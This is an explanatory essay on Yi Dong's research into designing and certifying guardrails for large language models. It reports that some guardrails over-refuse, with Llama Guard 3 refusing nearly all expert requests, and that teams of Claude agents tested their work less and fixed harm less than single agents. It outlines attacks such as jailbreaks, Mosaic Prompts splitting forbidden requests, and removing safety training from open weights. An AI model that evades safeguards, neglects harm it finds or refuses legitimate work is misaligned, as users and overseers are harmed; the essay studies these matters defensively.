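# Yi Dong on designing and certifying guardrails for large language models

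## What Yi Dong argues and why

A large language model generates text by predicting likely continuations from patterns in a very large body of training text. Companies that build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants on these models usually put software between the model and the public to catch requests and answers that should not get through. Researchers call this software a guardrail, or safety layer. Yi Dong, a lecturer in artificial intelligence at the University of Liverpool, studies how engineers should build guardrails.

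Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a guardrail needs the whole development cycle that engineers give to safety-critical software, such as the software in cars and aircraft: specification, design, implementation, integration, verification, validation and release. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024, and a first version had circulated since February under the title *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Nine authors share the thesis. Dong and Ronghui Mu contributed equally, Xiaowei Huang is the corresponding author, and the other six come from Liverpool, Warwick, Loughborough and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is a position paper, so it reviews tools and literature and argues for a process, but does not use that process to build a guardrail.

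### What a guardrail does

Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, typically a language model's input, output or both, and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risks in them. It works from outside the model. Before large language models, engineers mostly made neural networks safer from the inside, by changing their architecture or training. Developers still do some of this, for example by training a model on human ratings of its answers. But retraining a very large model is expensive, and a business that reaches a closed model such as ChatGPT only through its interface cannot change the model's internals, whereas a filter on inputs and outputs needs no access to them.

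Suppose a bank has written rules about what its customer-service chatbot must protect, and a user asks the chatbot for another customer's home address. The guardrail checks the request first, and if it detects an attempt to get personal data, it can block the request before it reaches the model. If the wording seems harmless and the request passes, the model drafts an answer and the guardrail checks the draft against the bank's rules. A draft that complies goes to the user. If the draft breaks a rule, the guardrail can block it, replace it with a preset warning or edit it until it is harmless. The guardrail can also wrongly block a legitimate request, such as one from a customer who wants to check the address on their own account, which is called a false refusal.

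Even this small case requires deciding what counts as a leak, and Dong and colleagues think much of the difficulty lies in such decisions, which come before anyone writes code. They define a requirement as a property that the guardrail must ensure in a given use. They sort the usual requirements into three groups: freedom from unintended responses such as hate speech; compliance with ethical principles, including fairness, privacy and copyright; and control of uncertainty and hallucination (the model's tendency to produce false statements). They leave out ordinary accuracy, which they consider a matter for the model rather than the guardrail, but concede that this division is less clear for robustness, the ability to withstand altered or hostile inputs.

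Dong argues for a full development cycle because these requirements differ between countries and between uses, and are difficult to meet together. A company's internal tool, for example, may need less privacy protection than a public one. Each requirement is hard to meet even by itself, several usually apply at once, and some conflict. An engineer who starts from a tool and adds rules as problems turn up has no set stage for addressing these difficulties. Dong therefore wants a team from several disciplines to begin by writing a specification, which provides that stage.

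Dong and colleagues write that fairness and toxicity are hard to define precisely, especially without a concrete context, so they propose defining them separately for each application. This makes the analogy with aircraft software easier to defend against the objection that such software has a precise specification and "toxic" does not. It also makes the method much more work, because little of the work on one guardrail will be reusable unchanged for the next.

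### The tools of early 2024

Dong and colleagues test their complaint against three open-source tools, Llama Guard, Nvidia NeMo and Guardrails AI, which they chose because they could reproduce them. They set aside the products of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which were either closed or too thinly documented. This choice is reasonable for a review, but it leaves out the guardrails that most of the public was encountering at the time.

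Meta's Llama Guard is a version of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, trained further solely to judge requests and answers. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), that training used a red-teaming dataset, which comes from deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and Llama Guard gives its verdict as one token, "safe" or "unsafe". The operator lists the categories of forbidden content in ordinary language and can replace the list without retraining, because language models can follow a new instruction with few or no examples. The bank would add a category for the disclosure of customer data, and Llama Guard would judge the request and the draft answer against it.

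Dong and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the verdict is correct, because it depends on how well the model understands the category and how accurately it predicts. The same is true of every learned classifier. Their objection is more about the missing guarantee than about a measured failure rate.

Nvidia NeMo (the guardrail toolkit, whose full name is NeMo Guardrails) relies on scripts. The bank would store sample requests under "canonical forms", short standard phrases for what a user wants, and would write a dialogue flow for each in Colang, a language that Nvidia designed for the purpose. When a request arrives, a small model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and NeMo looks up the stored forms that lie nearest. A large language model then does three things in turn:

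1. It settles on the user's intent, working from the closest candidates and with the randomness of its output turned down to zero.
2. It proposes the next step, with the most similar scripted flows in front of it as examples.
3. It writes the reply, using the five most relevant intents for the chatbot and any relevant pieces of stored data.

NeMo also comes with ready-made checks for facts, hallucinations and harmful content. Dong and colleagues see the lookup as the weak point, because the whole system's effectiveness depends on it. If a user asks for an address in words unlike any stored example, the search may return the wrong form, and then the bank's script for refusing such requests won't run.

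Guardrails AI focuses on the model's output. The developer writes a specification in RAIL, a form of XML, that states the structure and types a valid answer must have. The developer then activates the specification as a "guard", adds classifiers for checks that need judgment, such as toxicity, and wraps the guard around the model. When an answer fails, the tool sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new answer. The bank might allow a reply to contain only an account status and a branch number, so a reply with a street address would fail.

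Dong and colleagues object that the tool handled only text, not images or audio. Its design also limits it, because software can check the structure of an answer exactly but not its toxicity. For toxicity, the tool has to fall back on a classifier, and then it has the same problem as Llama Guard.

Llama Guard, NeMo and Guardrails AI are all neural-symbolic systems in the broad sense that they combine learned models with explicit rules or logic. Dong and colleagues classify them using a scale of types from earlier work. They put Llama Guard and NeMo in Type 1, where a learned system takes in symbols such as words and outputs symbols. They put Guardrails AI in Type 2, where a rule-based core calls on learned components. Type 1 seems a little low for NeMo, whose Colang scripts are explicit rules, but it does reflect how much the learned parts do around those scripts. In either type, the rules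 and the learned parts are only loosely connected.

### Infrastructure without a method

Dong and colleagues complain more generally that all three tools provide a language for describing rules and an example workflow, but that no comprehensive study shows whether or how a developer can use these to build a satisfactory guardrail. They ask how such tools handle unforeseen situations, and whether their languages allow rules and learned components to interact in useful ways. Each rule also applies independently of the others, and it is unclear what happens when two rules conflict or when the meaning of a term drifts over time.

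They would like to see learned and symbolic components combined more tightly. Learned components would handle the frequent cases, for which there is plenty of data, and symbolic components would handle the rare ones, where data is scarce and a person may want to inspect the reasoning. They mention systems that carry out symbolic reasoning inside a neural network (Type 6 on the same scale) as a possible route. The paper offers this as a direction for research and does not supply a design.

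*AI Ethics by Design* (2024), by other researchers, criticizes the same tools for being hard to customize. NeMo's predefined dialogue paths may be too rigid where regulation changes fast, Llama Guard's categories may miss the norms of a particular industry or culture, and Guardrails AI may fit badly with a company's own data. A more flexible tool would address that criticism but do little to address the one Dong and colleagues make, because even with a tool that can express any rule, the developer still has to work out which rules are right and how to show that they hold.

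Meta has since released newer versions of Llama Guard built on later Llama models. Some of these classify images as well as text, so the complaint about images is out of date, at least for Llama Guard. The basic designs of the tools seem to have changed less. In 2026 *Dynamic coherence windows* still described NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI as rule-based filtering and output validation, and named learned safety classifiers as the more recent addition to the field. Releasing newer versions of a tool does not by itself answer the complaint about method.

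### Where the view comes from

Dong came to language models from control engineering. The University of Liverpool's list of Dong's *Research outputs* starts in 2019 with managing electricity demand in a smart grid, followed by bidding strategies for battery storage. According to the University of Southampton, where Dong later held a fellowship, Dong completed a doctorate at Manchester in 2021 and then took a research post at Liverpool. After that, the titles shift to robots with learned controllers and ways of showing that they are dependable. One paper applies probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system is to reach a bad state. Another, from 2023, covers reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine-learning components. A safety argument is a structured case that links the claim that a system is safe enough to the evidence for it.

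The projects of those years follow the same pattern. The University of Liverpool's *Projects* page lists Dong as a collaborator on SOLITUDE (2020–2022), which aimed to produce a safety argument for autonomous underwater vehicles. The plan was to extend the existing method for conventional hardware and software to the deep-learning parts. Dong also worked on FOCETA (2020–2023), a European project that looked for ways to verify each change to a system after release without verifying everything again. Huang led both projects at Liverpool.

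The 2024 thesis is similar to the earlier work on the underwater vehicle, with a chatbot in place of the vehicle. This connection is partly inferred from dates and subjects, but the position paper gives it some support by citing the 2023 paper on reliability both as an example of certification with statistical guarantees and as a model for safety arguments.

Dong's argument came directly out of a project called "Safeguarding Large Language Models", which Dong led in 2023–2024 with Huang and Mu as collaborators. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, funded the project. Dong lists the grant under *PI Projects* as £30,000, a small sum more suited to a review and an argument than to building and certifying a product. The position paper acknowledges support from the institute and from a British research council project on verifying neural networks.

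RobustifAI, a related project with much more funding, runs from June 2025 to May 2028 under the EU's Horizon Europe program, with a budget of about €9 million and 18 partners. Huang leads it and Dong is a collaborator. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it aims to develop a rigorous methodology for designing and deploying robust generative AI, partly through principled ways of integrating neural models with symbolic techniques. The project covers more than guardrails, but its aim clearly resembles that of the 2024 paper.

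### What the 2025 survey adds

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) return to the subject at greater length in *Safeguarding large language models*, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. They repeat the core of the earlier argument almost word for word, including the development cycle, the mixed team and the neural-symbolic design, and what they add is mostly breadth.

The survey covers three more tools. Two of them, Guidance AI and LMQL, constrain the model as it generates text by ruling out continuations that would break a stated format or condition, so there is less to catch afterwards. The third, TruLens, scores and monitors answers without blocking them. Dong and colleagues compare all six tools on eight properties. Every tool has some provision for hallucination and toxicity. Only NeMo has any for privacy, only Llama Guard has any for legality, and no tool has any for robustness.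 The comparison records only whether a tool addresses a property, not how well it does so.

The gap at robustness matters because the survey also catalogs attacks, sorted by how much access the attacker has. In *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, the survey's preprint, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which three external guardrails, including NeMo, only marginally reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety measures). They also point out a drawback of open tools, which is that an attacker with a full copy of Llama Guard can search for wording that defeats the model and the guardrail together. Another attack, Mosaic Prompts, splits a forbidden request into harmless pieces, puts them to the model in separate conversations and assembles the answers, so a guardrail that checks each answer separately finds nothing harmful.

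The journal version also covers systems that the position paper hardly discussed. Agents, which are language models that can plan and use tools, may take actions that are hard to foresee, so Dong and colleagues call for stricter controls and oversight of them. For models that handle images, video or sound, they find separate guardrails for different media but no general framework. They also consider how far a guardrail can protect a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the safety training away or modify the model directly, and an external filter can do little to prevent this. They conclude that guardrails are "a necessary, though not sufficient, component" of a trustworthy system.

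## Setting requirements and settling conflicts between them

Dong and colleagues recommend starting work on a guardrail by writing a specification. A popular shortcut is to have a classifier estimate how toxic each answer is and to block every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Dong and colleagues object that such thresholds have no valid justification. An engineer can count the answers that a threshold of 0.7 blocks, but has no special expertise in judging whether those answers should be blocked.

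### Why engineers need help

Part of the problem is defining fairness. People can read a single answer and argue about whether it is toxic, but Dong and colleagues expect fairness to depend on how the distribution of answers differs between groups. A bank's chatbot may be right to refuse to discuss a loan with one customer. If it refuses customers with foreign names twice as often as everyone else, that is probably improper, but a filter that examines one answer at a time cannot detect the difference. Before writing a fairness requirement, the team has to decide which groups to compare, on what outcome, and how large a gap to tolerate.

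The law also varies between countries. The position paper cites the EU's AI Act and data-protection regulation, along with California's consumer privacy act, as sources of strict rules on sharing and keeping data. A bank with customers in Munich and Los Angeles needs someone to turn those rules into conditions that software can check.

Rules for specialist uses can also contradict general principles. Dong and colleagues give the example of crime prevention, where words such as "guns" and "crime" are common but a general filter may treat them as harmful. A police analyst would know this immediately, but the engineer might not learn it until users complain.

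Dong and colleagues offer two ideas to guide the mixed team they want for this work. The first is socio-technical theory, which treats the social and technical sides of a system as interdependent. They trace it to work by Trist and Bamforth in the 1950s. A team at the bank that followed it would look beyond the chatbot. If a strict guardrail refuses too many questions about addresses, customers will phone the call center instead, and hurried staff may give out addresses without proper checks. The bank would then leak more data than before, even though the guardrail met its privacy requirement.

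Their other idea is the "whole system" approach, which brings local stakeholders together to find a joint solution and keeps them involved as conditions change. Dong and colleagues write that it has worked in healthcare, citing *Whole-system approaches to improving the health and wellbeing of healthcare workers* by Brand, Thompson Coon and colleagues (2017). That review gives the claim only modest support. Brand and colleagues reviewed programs to improve the health of hospital and clinic staff. The eleven studies they found, four of them randomized trials, differed too much to pool. Eight reported significant improvements in self-reported mental health and two in body mass index. The reviewers also checked each program against five whole-system recommendations, such as responding to local needs and visible leadership, and programs that followed more of them did not appear to work better.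 The review also doesn't address writing specifications, so the case for a mixed team rests much more on the crime-prevention example than on the healthcare record.

The papers are also rather vague about who would be on the team. They name developers, users and people affected by AI as the stakeholders whose consensus should produce community standards. At the bank, the affected people would include those whose data is in the records but who never use the chatbot. The papers do not list the disciplines needed, but the regulations they cite imply a role for lawyers, and their appeals to fairness, accountability and transparency imply one for ethicists. Their use of socio-technical theory, and a remark that guardrails should take care of social norms and cultural practices, suggest a role for social scientists. But the papers give none of these experts a specific job, and they provide no procedure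 for when the experts fail to agree.

### Where requirements collide

Disagreement is likely because requirements often conflict. Dong and colleagues give the most space to the conflict between safety and useful answers. They cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that ChatGPT's replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. This is weak evidence about guardrails, because a company can fine-tune a model to give short replies without any external filter. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Dong and colleagues also cite, attribute the changes in GPT-4 mainly to fine-tuning and the choice of evaluation data. Safety and usefulness do still conflict, since a guardrail could be made perfectly safe by refusing every request, but the model would then give no useful answers.

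On the conflict between fairness and privacy, the position paper relies on *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022), an article on computer vision by Sony's head of AI ethics. Developers need large numbers of candid pictures of many kinds of people to make a vision system work equally well for everybody, but privacy law tends to restrict collecting them. IBM ran into this problem with Diversity in Faces, a dataset it built to reduce bias in face recognition. The pictures came from Flickr under licenses that covered copyright, but the people in them had not agreed to their use as training data. Lawsuits followed, including some against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their own models fairer.

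Xiang points out that even checking whether a dataset is diverse requires demographic labels. Similarly, to find out whether the guardrail on the bank's chatbot refuses some ethnic groups more often, somebody has to record or guess customers' ethnicity, and the bank may have good privacy reasons not to hold that information.

Robustness can also conflict with fairness. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool by taking a majority vote over randomly altered copies of an input, but Dong and colleagues warn in their survey that it causes a fairness problem. The alterations can reduce accuracy more on some kinds of input than on others. A guardrail might, for example, lose more accuracy for people who write in a minority dialect.

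Dong and colleagues concede that it may never be possible to fully resolve conflicts between requirements, especially in a general framework for all contexts. They want each guardrail to cover a specific, well-defined scenario, where a team can decide which requirements are critical and which it can relax.

### From finding a conflict to choosing a design

Dong and colleagues turn to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do, for a method. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) observe in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* that different stakeholders bring inconsistent goals, which developers must eventually reconcile if the software is to succeed. In this kind of method, analysts write the goals as logical statements and look for a boundary condition, a possible situation in which normally compatible goals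 contradict each other.

The bank might require the chatbot never to disclose one customer's address to another and to always show customers the details of their own accounts. These requirements conflict when a couple with a joint account separates and one of them asks for the account details, which include the other's new address. The bank can use logic to find this conflict before launch, but not to resolve it. It could leave addresses out of joint-account details or send such requests to a member of staff. To choose, it has to use decision theory to compare how likely and how bad each option's consequences are.

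Dong and colleagues describe the method as a combination of logic and decision theory, but do not work through a guardrail example. It would suit the bank's address rule much better than "do not be toxic", which nobody can write as a logical formula without first defining toxicity.

With a neural-symbolic division of labor, a learned classifier in the running guardrail would handle questions about balances and opening hours, and an explicit rule would set which goal takes priority in a rare case such as the separated couple.

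Under this division, the rule can apply only after the system recognizes a request as one of the rare ones, and with free text that usually takes another learned classifier. An attacker who disguises the request well enough will bypass the rule.

When no design satisfies every requirement, Dong and colleagues propose comparing the candidates by their Pareto front, the set of designs that no other candidate beats on one requirement without doing worse on another. For example, a bank might compare three hypothetical guardrails. A misses 2% of harmful requests and falsely refuses 10% of legitimate ones, B misses 5% and falsely refuses 4%, and C misses 6% and falsely refuses 8%. B does better than C on both measures, so the bank can discard C without deciding which kind of error matters more. A and B form the front, which doesn't rank them, because A misses fewer harmful requests but B falsely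 refuses fewer legitimate ones.

The choice depends on how common harmful requests are and on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. Suppose that 100 requests in every 10,000 are harmful. A then misses 2 and falsely refuses 990, while B misses 5 and falsely refuses 396. Choosing A prevents 3 misses but adds 594 false refusals, or 198 for each miss prevented. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, A is the better choice when a miss is more than 2(1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false refusal. This threshold falls from 198 when 1% of requests are harmful to 18 when 10% are.

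Engineers can measure the rates, but whether one leaked address is worse than 198 irritated customers is a value judgment, and the person whose address leaks may well disagree with the bank.

The measured rates can also be misleading. If the test contained only 100 harmful requests, B would have missed only one fewer than C. This is a good reason to combine the Pareto front with statistical certification of each requirement, as Dong and colleagues advise.

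### The trust-adjusted guardrail

Hu, Dong and Huang, who also co-wrote the position paper, took an explicitly socio-technical approach to building a guardrail in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024). An ordinary guardrail would refuse a police officer who has a legitimate need for sensitive information, just as it would refuse anyone else, so they make the guardrail's decision depend on who is asking.

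A request that meets the safety conditions passes. One that fails them passes only if the user's trust score *T* is at least as high as a threshold β, and is otherwise refused. The threshold is lower for users verified by a reliable authority and higher for sensitive requests from users with weaker backing. Higher trust scores also give users access to more layers of a graded knowledge base.

The trust score combines two parts:

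*T* = η × *AT* + (1 − η) × *DT*

*AT*, or authority-verified trust, comes from third parties, such as a university that confirms an email address. It also depends on how closely the user's profession matches the topic of the request. *DT*, or direct interaction trust, comes from the user's own history with the system. Safe requests raise it, and unsafe requests, which are weighted more heavily, lower it. Old requests gradually stop counting.

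The weight η is 1 when the authority has the top rank, so only the credential matters. It is 0 when the authority ranks low or the user's average direct trust falls below a minimum. A user with a credential from a top-ranked authority but direct trust below the minimum meets both conditions, and the formula has no rule for choosing between them. The position paper had found the same fault in existing tools.

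For the experiment, Hu and colleagues gathered 520 harmful prompts from public datasets and added 3,000 safe ones. They could not use real credentials because of privacy restrictions, so they invented users with professions and ratings. They sorted the sensitive prompts by whether the topic fell within the user's professional domain, configured every system to recognize the user as an expert, and counted how many requests each system granted.

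| System | In-domain requests granted | Out-of-domain requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-adjusted guardrail | 97.53% | 0.83% |
| Llama Guard | 96.30% | 89.94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.32% | 3.63% |
| Nvidia NeMo | 48.15% | 40.94% |
| GPT-4 | 27.16% | 3.07% |

Most of the published percentages fit a split of 162 in-domain and 358 out-of-domain prompts, so 0.83% would be about three prompts. Llama Guard and NeMo granted both kinds at similar rates, which suggests the user's profession had little effect on their decisions. Llama Guard 3 refused nearly everything. GPT-4 distinguished between the two kinds but still refused the expert most of the time.

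The trust-adjusted guardrail clearly does what its designers wanted. But the experiment counts a grant as correct when the topic matches the user's profession, which is much the same criterion the guardrail uses, so the result doesn't show whether a match is a good enough reason to answer. Many of the prompts came from collections that researchers compiled to check that models refuse, so a developer who thinks no chatbot should answer them would consider the 97.53% figure a failure. The comparison also omits the false refusal rate on the 3,000 safe prompts, although false refusals were the reason for building the system.

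In a demonstration with a hazardous chemistry question, Hu and colleagues required a score of 0.8 for general information and 0.95 for the most dangerous details. They give no reason for either threshold, although all three had co-authored the complaint about unjustified toxicity thresholds. They also report no consultation with chemists, police officers, lawyers or the public.

In a further experiment, they left out one variable at a time, and the results suggest how much depends on such choices. For a user with a mid-ranked authority, the guardrail applied its most relaxed setting in 61.11% of interactions. That share rose to 82.78% without the third parties' ratings and fell to 43.33% without the ranking of authorities. The list of possible trust attributes also includes family background. It is hard to see how a guardrail could use that fairly or collect it without intruding on privacy,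 and a lawyer or ethicist on the team would probably have objected.

Hu and colleagues suggest a "zero-trust zone" for topics with catastrophic potential, where access would require a human expert's authorization as well as a high score. This would be safer than the demonstration, which required only the score. They could also have varied β and published the rates at each setting, which would have given an operator something like a Pareto front to choose from instead of a single design.

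### Several agents, and who is responsible for the whole

In October 2025 the Liverpool researchers, with co-authors from Southampton, extended the argument to systems in which several language-model agents work together. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that good behavior by each agent does not make the whole system responsible. They want agreement across the system, with agents interpreting instructions in the same way and reaching coherent joint decisions. For example, two self-driving cars may each respond sensibly to a warning to slow down, but in different ways. The researchers rate ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, and find that none has adequate security safeguards.

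Hu and colleagues think conflicts between agents will always arise and need to be managed. They sketch a more detailed, three-layer version of the logic-and-decision-theory method. Formal verification would standardize the meaning of ambiguous instructions, probabilistic updating would weigh contradictory information by the reliability of its source, and decision theory would balance goals against ethical constraints.

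They are also more definite about the people involved, whom they assign to four stages:

- **Design:** regulators translate ethical principles into technical specifications and set the limits of acceptable behavior.
- **Development:** experts build in safety guarantees, checks on agreement and measures of uncertainty.
- **Deployment:** evaluators compare the system's real performance with users' needs and society's standards.
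- **Maintenance:** monitors watch for new patterns of behavior and adapt the system.

AI moderators would handle routine oversight, and human moderators would handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. Under this scheme, a regulator would presumably choose between 0.8 and 0.95. Hu and colleagues do not explain how the regulator would decide, and their call for interdisciplinary guidance is as general as the one in 2024.

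Their paper contains no experiment, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide a test of its central claim in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to teams of agents running on the same model, and two of the programming tasks had conflicting requirements. In one, a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the other 73, the average comes to at least $1,445.

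With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. The other programming task was a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, and on that task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer who tests one agent therefore learns little about how a team of the same agents will settle a conflict.

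Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to try to fix harm when they found it. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder on the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a single safety lead with authority to change any part of the system. A similar combination, with an ethics lead, worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals with Opus 4.1.

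These results support Hu and colleagues on the main point, at least for Claude models, and are encouraging for anyone who wants to begin with a specification. They also suggest a weakness in the four-stage scheme, because regulators, experts, evaluators and monitors are each responsible for one stage and could all miss a harm that crosses stages, as the coders did. The safety lead in the experiments was an AI agent, so it is uncertain how far the lesson applies to people. The researchers also fixed the 95% target in advance, which leaves open who should set it. Even so, a named person with authority over all four stages seems an obvious addition to the scheme.

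## Verifying and certifying a guardrail

Once the bank's team has agreed on its requirements, somebody has to show that the guardrail meets them. In the position paper, Dong and colleagues look to two safety standards for a way to do this. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and aviation authorities accept it as a basis for approval. Under both, the evidence an engineer has to produce depends on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C assigns Level A, which has the most objectives, to software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and Level E, which has none, to software with no effect on safety. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could avoid the harm.

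Both standards also require engineers to trace each requirement to the design and the tests, in both directions. This is hard for a guardrail, because nobody can identify which weights in Llama Guard implement the bank's rule about addresses. Some of the required tests also suit neural networks poorly. At Level A, engineers must show that each condition in a program's decisions can affect the outcome by itself. A neural network contains few such explicit decisions, and a single input runs nearly all of its code, so it could pass this test without anyone learning whether its verdicts are right. Dong and colleagues name the standards but do not go through their clauses, and they mainly borrow the order of work.

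They suggest organizing that work with the V-model. Its left arm runs down from requirements to components, its right arm runs up from small tests to large ones, and each design stage sits opposite the test that checks it. If the team plans each test alongside the matching design stage, it finds out early when a requirement is too vague to test. Dong and colleagues do not work through an example, but for the bank's rule about addresses the pairs might look like this:

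| Design stage | Decision at the bank | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | At most 1 in 1,000 attempts to get another customer's address may succeed | Acceptance test on requests like those the chatbot will meet |
| System design | The guardrail checks both the request and the draft answer | System test of whether the second check catches what the first misses |
| Integration design | A classifier spots joint-account cases and passes them to a fixed rule | Integration test of whether the rule runs when it should |
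| Component design | The rule sends those cases to a member of staff | Component test of the rule on every type of joint account |

The team needs to know how many attempts the acceptance test requires. If the true leak rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. After 2,995 attempts without a leak, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that it has met its requirement. A test plan that tolerates one leak needs about 4,740 attempts. The evidence for release would include these results, the results of the smaller tests, the names of the people who approved the requirement and an argument connecting them. If the bank later retrains the classifier, the team has to repeat much of the testing.

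### Randomized smoothing

Those 2,995 attempts represent the attacks the team expected, and an attacker will look for wording the team didn't think of. Dong and colleagues worry about an endless cycle in which each defense lasts only until someone finds a stronger attack. They want guarantees that hold against every attack up to a permitted size. One of their main candidates for providing these is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its best-known form in 2019. They also suggest using the certified bound as the guardrail's score, or training the language model to improve that bound.

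Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into "safe" and "unsafe", and each input is a list of numbers. Smoothing then takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and adopt the verdict with the most votes.
3. From the count, calculate *p*, a lower confidence bound on the share of votes that the winner would get from an unlimited number of copies.
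4. If *p* is above one half, calculate the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has probability *p* below it.

The majority verdict stays the same under any change to the input shorter than *R*, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16.

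The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an input overlap with the noisy copies of its neighbors. If an attacker moves the input by a distance *d*, the winner's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a move of 1 leaves the winner with at least 63% of the votes, and its share can't fall to one half until the move reaches 1.16. More noise raises σ, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p*.

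Collecting the votes takes more compute than the calculation does. Even if every copy gets the same verdict, it takes 299 copies to support *p* = 0.99 with 95% confidence, and for a guardrail like Llama Guard each copy requires another run of a language model. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the verdict, so if the classifier wrongly labels a request safe, smoothing may certify that the wrong verdict is stable.

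Text raises a more basic difficulty because an engineer can't add numerical noise directly to words. The engineer can convert the words into vectors, as NeMo does for its lookup, and add the noise to those. But the radius then measures distance between vectors, while the bank cares about differences in meaning. "What is my address?" and "What is her address?" differ by one word and may have nearby vectors, although the guardrail should pass the first and block the second. It should also block a long, polite paraphrase of the second question, but its vector may be much further away.

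Other methods alter or erase parts of the text itself. Dong and colleagues cite two, one by Robey and colleagues that takes a vote over altered prompts and one by Kumar and colleagues that certifies a safety filter. Such guarantees hold only when an attacker adds or changes a limited amount of text, so they are useful against someone who attaches a string of odd characters to a request, but not against someone who rewrites the whole request.

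In their discussion of hallucination, Dong and colleagues note that language models mainly produce probabilities for words, while most applications depend on meanings. They point to semantic entropy, which groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how uncertain the model is. This is a better measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't supply a radius.

### Smoothing among agents

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by having agents exchange numbers. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo form a ring and communicate only with their neighbors. Each starts with a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for a position or an opinion. The agents adjust their numbers in rounds until they agree. Some agents are malicious and sometimes report a false number within a set distance of the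 true one. Any agent may also hallucinate.

The defense applies smoothing twice. Before an agent accepts a neighbor's number, it sends the neighbor several slightly altered versions of the same query. It then makes its own decision from many noisy versions of everything it has received. Both times, it discards the most extreme results and averages the rest. To reduce calls to the model, it starts with a small batch of samples and takes more only if the answers vary a lot.

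Hu and colleagues measured how far the honest agents ended up from where they would have been with no malicious agents. The average distance was 0.1251 without the defense and 0.0129 with it. They report a 90.24% improvement, although those two averages give 89.7%. In a second simulation, ten drones kept their formation much better with the defense, but the evidence is a set of plotted flight paths.

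These are measurements against particular liars, from fixed starting values. Hu and colleagues also divide an agent's possible decisions into regions and prove that the most likely region stays the same as long as the change in the agent's inputs is shorter than *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ)), where *p*ᴀ is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely region and *p*ʙ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. With only two regions, *p*ʙ = 1 − *p*ᴀ and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ).

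They regard the simulations as validating this guarantee, but they report neither σ nor a certified radius, so readers can't tell whether the false numbers fell within the bound. The theorem also applies to an agent's most common decision, whereas the agents in the experiment acted on a trimmed average. If 60% of an agent's samples are near 0 and 40% are near 1, the most common decision is near 0 but the average is near 0.4.

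They also argue that each smoothed agent shrinks the false information passing through it by a factor of 1 − Φ(*R*/σ). This would be a valuable result for large networks, but they interpret the formula without proving it. The formula also implies that an agent with a radius of zero, whose stability has not been certified, would still halve the false information. The experiment is an encouraging test of the defense, but it does not yet provide a certificate.

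### Counting failures by how often they will happen

An older method from Liverpool comes closer to the evidence that the bank needs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which a journal published in 2023, estimate the probability that a classifier will get its next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and add up the failure rates:

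λ = Σ *Op*ᵢ × λᵢ

In this formula, λᵢ is the failure rate in cell *i*, and *Op*ᵢ is the chance that the next input falls there. The *Op* values make up the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use.

Suppose 90% of the bank's requests concern balances, and the guardrail fails on 0.1% of them. Another 9% are ordinary address requests, with a failure rate of 1%, and the remaining 1% involve joint accounts, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is then 0.38%, and more than half of the failures come from the rare joint-account requests.

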